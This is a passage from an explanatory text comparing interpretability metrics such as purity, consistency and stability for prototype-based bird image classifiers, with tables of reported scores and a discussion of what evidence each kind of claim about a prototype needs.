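Purity is the share of the ten patches most similar to a prototype that contain the same part. If seven of the ten show a wing, the purity is 0.7. Consistency, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures whether a prototype matches the same part across different photographs. Schlinge and colleagues use a version that records how often each part falls inside the prototype's box and averages these frequencies over the parts. Stability measures whether a match survives small changes to the photograph. Schlinge and colleagues slightly alter the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, add noise and compression, and measure how much the similarity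 changes.

The table takes its purity scores from Janusz and colleagues, its stability scores from Schlinge and colleagues, and its other scores from *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025). The ProtoMask network cuts a photograph into segments and processes each one separately, so pixels outside a segment's rectangle can't affect a match.

| Network | Purity | Consistency (%) | Background in highlighted region (%) | Change in similarity (%) |
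|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | 47 | 26 | 17 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 | 31 | 73 | 49 |
| PIP-Net, 28 × 28 grid | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| PIP-Net, 7 × 7 grid | 0.34 | 48 | 62 | 0.5 |
| ProtoQuant | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| ProtoMask | – | 6 | 30 | – |

Except in the original PIP-Net, most of these prototypes don't consistently match one part. A purity of 0.47 means that only about five of the ten closest patches show the same part. PIP-Net's 0.93 depends at least partly on its finer grid. With the usual 7 × 7 grid, its purity was 0.34, but Janusz and colleagues also trained less of the underlying network in that version, which may explain some of the difference.

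PIP-Net with the coarser grid is by far the most stable network in the table, and 62% of its highlighted regions is background. Whether that is a lot depends on how much of the photograph the bird fills. The highlighted region is always the top 5% of pixels, so the part on the bird is 38% of 5%, or 1.9% of the photograph. Meinert and colleagues report that PIP-Net's regions cover 5.0% of the bird, so the bird must fill roughly 38% of the photograph, and a randomly placed region would also be about 62% background. PIP-Net's regions therefore seem no more likely than random ones to fall on the bird, while ProtoPNet's are much more likely to.

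The photographs in this comparison are cropped to the bird. Without cropping, PIP-Net's background share rises to 77%, which looks worse. But the same calculation suggests that the bird then fills only about 12% of the photograph, so random regions would be about 88% background and PIP-Net does better than chance. (These baselines come from averages, so they could be off by several points.)

ProtoPNet's consistency score rises from 47% to 64% without cropping, but its highlighted regions also cover 22% of the bird instead of 10%. A larger region includes more parts, so a box that always contains the breast, the belly and a wing could score well under this definition without singling out any of them. ProtoMask scores low even though its segments often cover much of the bird, which Meinert and colleagues attribute to the segmentation differing from one photograph to the next. They also trained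 all the networks with the same routine, which didn't suit each one equally, so the figures may understate what the designs can do.

A perfect purity score would show only that the prototype corresponds to one named part, not that the part is typical of the class. The ten patches closest to the speckled-breast prototype could be the breasts of the ten young robins, which would give it a purity of 1.0 even though 90% of robins have no speckles. The brown wing could also score 1.0, even though most birds with brown wings aren't robins. Purity depends only on the ten closest patches, so it doesn't measure how many robins lack the part or how many other birds have it. The annotation also labels the part only as "breast", so five speckled breasts and five red ones would get the same perfect score.

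A low purity score doesn't show that a part is atypical, either. A prototype in a crow classifier might respond to glossy black feathers, which cover the whole bird. Its closest patches would show wings, backs and heads, so its purity would be low, even though nearly every crow has such feathers.

### Evidence for each claim

A patch prototype can in principle support any of the five claims, but the evidence has to fit a part.

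| Claim | Evidence for a patch prototype |
|---|---|
| Influence | The class score changes when researchers remove the prototype, or alter the part it matched. |
| Content | Changing a named property inside the box weakens the match, and changing the pixels outside it doesn't. |
| Similarity | People who know the relevant property find it in new patches that the model scores as close. |
| Class | In a random sample of the class, most members have the part. |
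| Use | People predict the model's decisions better with the patch than without it. |

The influence claim is the easiest to establish and requires the least of the picture, since it can be true of a cheek, a branch or a blank space. It is hard to alter one part of a photograph cleanly, so some researchers use FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with five interchangeable parts. They can remove the beak, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the explanation gave the beak the right importance. On the dataset's combined score for explanations, which runs from 0 to 1, Janusz and colleagues report 0.73 for ProtoQuant and 0.48 for ProtoPNet.

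The claim about a prototype's content has to be established before the claims about similarity and class, because neither people nor programs can look for a part that hasn't been identified. In ProtoPNet, the box around an image patch isn't enough to establish that content. High purity helps, but it doesn't show which property of the part matters, and Nauta and colleagues' test addresses that only for the five characteristics it changes.

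Once a patch has a description, researchers can test the class claim mostly by counting. The bird dataset includes labels for visual attributes as well as parts, so where a label fits the description, they could count how many robins and how many other birds have that attribute. They should report both numbers, because a user could read the patch as "most robins have this" or as "a bird with this is probably a robin". In the invented dataset, the first statement is false for the speckled breast and the second is true.

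An image patch can support a claim about a class only for the part it shows. Someone who sees one patch with a speckled breast and another with a red one might imagine a robin with both, and separate counts of how often each appears wouldn't correct the mistake. Showing the full photograph around each patch would help, along with a caption such as "speckled breast, found in one robin in ten and hardly any other bird".
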